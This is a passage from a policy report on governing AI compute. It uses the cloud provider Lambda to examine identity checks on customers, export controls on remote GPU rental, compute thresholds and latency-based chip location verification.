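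The objection that identity checks are burdensome applies more strongly to the 2024 proposal, which would require them for every foreign account holder, however small the account. The Commerce Department estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the record would take an employee 20 minutes on average. At $100 an hour, that is about $33, slightly more than Lambda charges for a whole day on an A10, one of its cheapest GPUs. A provider would bear this cost mainly when an account was opened, so it would matter little for a regular customer, but the provider might reasonably decide that small foreign accounts were not worth the expense.

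For many researchers abroad, Lambda's existing rules are probably a bigger obstacle. Someone in Brazil cannot buy from Lambda, and someone in Germany with only a debit card has to find another way to pay.

Anthropic, Lambda's largest customer, is an American company, so the proposal also would not have required Lambda to verify its identity or report its training runs unless a foreign owner held at least a quarter of it or had substantial control. A foreign customer such as the student in Santiago would have needed verification even to rent one A10 for an afternoon.

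This makes more sense given that the rule began as a measure against hackers. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days, which would fall below any compute threshold. A rule aimed at dangerous AI development can exempt small accounts but needs to cover large domestic ones, so Heim and colleagues recommend extending checks to American customers at frontier scale. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two aims, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. For a provider like Lambda, that seems a better fit than the 2024 proposal. Commerce could move some way towards it by using the proposal's existing power to exempt particular types of account. It rejected a general exclusion for small providers, arguing that attackers would use them.

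### Objections from industry and others

Commerce received 21 comments when it first consulted on the identity checks in 2021. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers know how to get past them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made a similar complaint about the 2024 proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It supported the proposal's aim but argued that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective.

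Identity checks could be useful without stopping every attacker, though a stolen identity or a front company could defeat a simple check. Investigators would have payment details and IP addresses to follow up for two years after an account closed, and attackers would need time to set up a convincing false identity for each new account. It is uncertain how much this would help, and the Commerce Department said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

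Commerce's estimate of what the proposed rule would cost is not very informative. It ranges from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year, mostly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on about 25 providers. The high figure also includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing.

Other commenters warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, especially if Commerce used its power to restrict whole countries. This seems a real risk for small customers, who can switch easily, and the proposal makes it somewhat worse by leaving out the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Very large customers have fewer providers to choose from. Egan and Heim propose persuading other countries to adopt similar checks, if necessary by threatening to withhold American chips.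 That would take years, and some governments would resent it.

The checks also raise privacy concerns because providers would hold more personal information about their customers. Commerce proposed to limit access to the records and decided against requiring national identification numbers. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect more information, including home addresses and government identification numbers, but from far fewer people.

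### Splitting work to avoid a threshold

Any published threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by splitting larger sums into smaller transactions. Compliance also depends on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers.

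An AI developer could evade know-your-customer checks by dividing its work among several accounts or providers, or by renting through companies that hide its ownership. Splitting a training run across data centres slows it down, because links between them are usually much slower than links within one. The slowdown may shrink as distributed training methods improve, so providers cannot rely on it to prevent evasion.

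A provider can look for accounts that appear to belong to the same customer, but it cannot see what that customer rents elsewhere. To find out, providers would have to compare records, which could raise competition-law problems. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what companies may share. They also point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

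Checks on cloud customers would still miss a developer that owns its chips. Egan and Heim, like Heim and colleagues, want similar duties for large companies that supply their own compute, which the 2024 proposal would not have imposed. Compute thresholds would also miss small specialised models, which can be dangerous too. Egan and Heim give the example of models that could help develop biochemical weapons but need far too little compute to reach any such threshold.

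## Export controls, remote rental and chip tracking

Congress and the Commerce Department designed US export controls for goods that cross borders. A customer in Singapore who rents a GPU in Texas sends code and data across the border, but no goods. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

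Selling chips to the same customer can be illegal without a licence. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed one to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China ("restricted countries" below), or to that company's foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026 because the withdrawal of a later rule had put it in doubt (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

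The requirement applies only to destinations outside the United States, according to Tolomia (2026) in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* points out that a Chinese cloud company can therefore buy the same chips for a data centre in the United States, because nobody exports them.

### How the rules on remote use changed

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to create a single worldwide system of chip licences. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. Renting chips remained legal, but a customer who trained such a model in the United States and sent it abroad might have needed a licence. A cloud provider risked aiding a violation, so it was supposed to ask whether the customer planned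 to export the model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect two days later, as STR Trade's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights.

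On the same day in May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies from restricted countries. It warned that a licence may be necessary if a supplier knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but it did not ban such training. The warning covered shipments of chips to foreign cloud providers and also "support" from US persons, which an American company can give without shipping any chips. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider can't protect itself by refusing to ask how the model will be used.

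The November 2026 rule goes further because it also applies to ordinary commercial use. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies from restricted countries. If a data centre abroad takes on such customers later, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, are exempt.

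"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 334 B200s.

This limits how many chips a customer can use at once, so a customer could stay just below the limit for years. Even so, it is much stricter than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many operations.

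Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

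### A Chinese-owned customer asks for 64 GPUs

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company asks Lambda for 64 H100s in Texas for two weeks. At Lambda's listed cluster price, the rental would cost about $132,000. The cluster could perform roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in that time, nearly three quarters of the compute needed to train the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier.

In July 2025, Lambda accepted customers from Singapore but did not list China among the countries it served. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary applied, checking only its address would not reveal the parent. Lambda would still need to find out who owned the customer. US sanctions prohibit services to people and companies that the Treasury has blocked, and to companies in which they own half or more.

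The Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods or technology, is less of an obstacle to renting chips than to buying them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to BIS, recommended changing the rules to stop US providers from supplying listed companies with very large amounts of compute, which the existing list evidently did not do. Whether a customer has a listed parent company matters more for a sale. BIS (2025) suspended a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies, but the suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless BIS renews it.

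Lambda would also have to consider what the customer planned to do. A stated plan to fine-tune a shopping assistant would raise no concern. If the customer's parent company mainly supplied China's military intelligence services, Lambda would have good reason to refuse the rental or apply for a licence.

The November rule probably does not apply to this rental. It covers exports, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country, and a rental in Texas involves none of these. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", but the detailed text reads "wherever located" and Stan describes the rule as covering data centres anywhere, so a cautious provider might want a lawyer's opinion. In any case, 64 H100s come to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold.

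If the customer passed these checks, Lambda could rent it the cluster without an export licence, and the customer could download the model it trained. Even the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would not have prevented the download, because it applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 64 H100s more than 120 years.

The table shows how the answer changes with the location of the chips and with whether the customer rents or buys them.

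| Arrangement for 64 H100s | Is a US export licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Rental in Texas | Probably not |
| Rental in Japan | Not for this customer alone |
| Sale to the parent's data centre in Texas | No, if the chips stay there |
| Sale to the subsidiary in Singapore | Yes |
| Sale to the parent in China | Yes, with each application judged on its merits |

The answer for Japan depends on Lambda's other customers. BIS refers in one place to compute supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity", which leaves some doubt about whether Lambda must add its customers' compute together. If it must, twelve customers of this size would exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster also warn that data centres count as one if they share work over a network. In July 2025, Lambda had sites in Tokyo and Osaka, as well as in Germany, India, Israel, Italy and Australia.

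The last row reflects a change in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China and began considering applications for the H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and weaker chips case by case. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists conditions including a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China of half the volume sold in the United States. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

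Two bills could change the Texas rental. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of American chips as it controls exports. The bill would not itself ban the rental, but Commerce could then require a licence for it and choose the threshold. The Cloud Security Act would have a much smaller effect. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Either bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress takes office in January 2027.

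The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would not block the rental either, but it would require Lambda to verify the identities of the subsidiary and its parent before opening the account.

### Is rental easier to govern than sale?

Heim and Egan argue that remote rental is easier to control than chip sales, because a cloud provider can measure each customer's use and cut off access, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold. A government can still punish an illegal resale if it discovers one.

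Heim and Egan also argue that export controls have to be blunt, because a few advanced chips would add little to what a Chinese company can already do, but a buyer could combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can allow the small uses and still refuse the large one. Besides checks on the largest customers, Heim and Egan wanted providers to report twice a year how much compute each region was renting, so that the government could notice if many small rentals began to add up.

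The main weakness of this argument is that a provider can end a rental but cannot take back what the customer has already produced. In the example above, the subsidiary would have its model after two weeks. The ability to switch off access is useful against a long training run that the provider notices in time, but much less useful against a short one.

Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, accuses China of "simply renting what they can't buy". Heim and Egan acknowledge that rental could also help a Chinese developer indirectly, by letting it run its smaller jobs on American clouds and keep its own scarce chips for training large models. No threshold on individual customers would prevent that.

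The November rule applies to American chips in foreign data centres, which partly answers the common objection that strict rules will drive customers to foreign providers. A large Chinese customer that left Lambda for a provider in Malaysia would come under the rule if that provider used Nvidia chips. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

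If the rule does leave out data centres in the United States, it closes less of the loophole than Moolenaar suggests. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without a licence but would need one for the same rental in Malaysia. Renting in the United States has some advantages, since the chips stay within reach of American courts and the government could act quickly if it became worried. But the customer gets the same computing power in both places, so the different treatment is strange for a rule about remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce a clearer power to deal with it.

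### How to check where a chip is

Controls on sales work only if chips stay where the buyer said they would be, and some are moved elsewhere. In December 2025, the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, so Lambda could open a data centre in Singapore more easily than a local competitor.

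Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. He resigned in November 2026 but returned on 23 November, less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

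Location verification can detect a chip that has moved. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and cannot exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

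Suppose a buyer says that its chips are in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 750 kilometres in 2.5 milliseconds, half the round trip, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is.

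This method only places a chip within a region, which can be too large to be useful. A server in Hanoi could not easily distinguish a chip in Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, but busy or indirect network routes add delays, and the test may then fail to confirm a chip's location even when its owner has reported it truthfully.

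A missing reply could mean that the chip is in China, or that it is switched off, broken, or in a data centre that blocks outside connections for security. A smuggler who extracted the secret key could leave a device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place, although good hardware makes this difficult. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a company in Beijing used it remotely all day.

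### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tools

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text would require advanced chips and products containing them to have some form of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Licensed exporters would also have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere else, had gone to a different user, or showed signs of tampering. These duties would fall mainly on Nvidia, other chip designers, and companies that export finished servers.

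Nvidia opposes remote controls built into its chips. In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that any hidden way to disable a chip would be a weakness hackers could exploit. This is a strong objection to a remote off switch but a weaker one to location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a message. The checks would still add software that could have bugs, and foreign buyers might distrust a chip that reports to an American company.

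In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. Reuters reported that the location feature would use the delay in communications with Nvidia's servers. A legitimate operator could use the software to show a regulator that its chips had not moved, but a smuggler would not install it. A voluntary tool can therefore help with enforcement only if regulators or sellers treat its absence as a reason to investigate.

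### Lambda as operator and as seller

Location checks would be easy for Lambda to pass. Its chips are in data centres with known addresses, it needs them online to earn money, and it would notice if a server disappeared. The checks might be useful for its sites abroad, where BIS could confirm without sending an inspector that exported chips were still in Tokyo or Sydney. But the main export-control risk in Lambda's present business is that a restricted company rents the chips through a subsidiary or a front, and only checks on customers, not on location, can address that.

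Lambda's risk was different when it sold workstations and servers. An American seller needs no export licence to deliver a server to an address in Ohio, but it breaks the law if it makes the sale knowing the buyer will export the server illegally. It can look for warning signs, such as a new company with no website that orders dozens of servers and asks for delivery to a freight forwarder. After delivery, the seller depends on the buyer's honesty, because the buyer can resell the server to someone the seller has never heard of.

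When Lambda stopped selling hardware, it removed that risk for new machines, but this gave it no control over the machines it had already sold. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, applies to future exports, so it would not require anyone to find those machines. Nvidia might be able to add location checks to some older chips through a software update, but the owner would have to install it.
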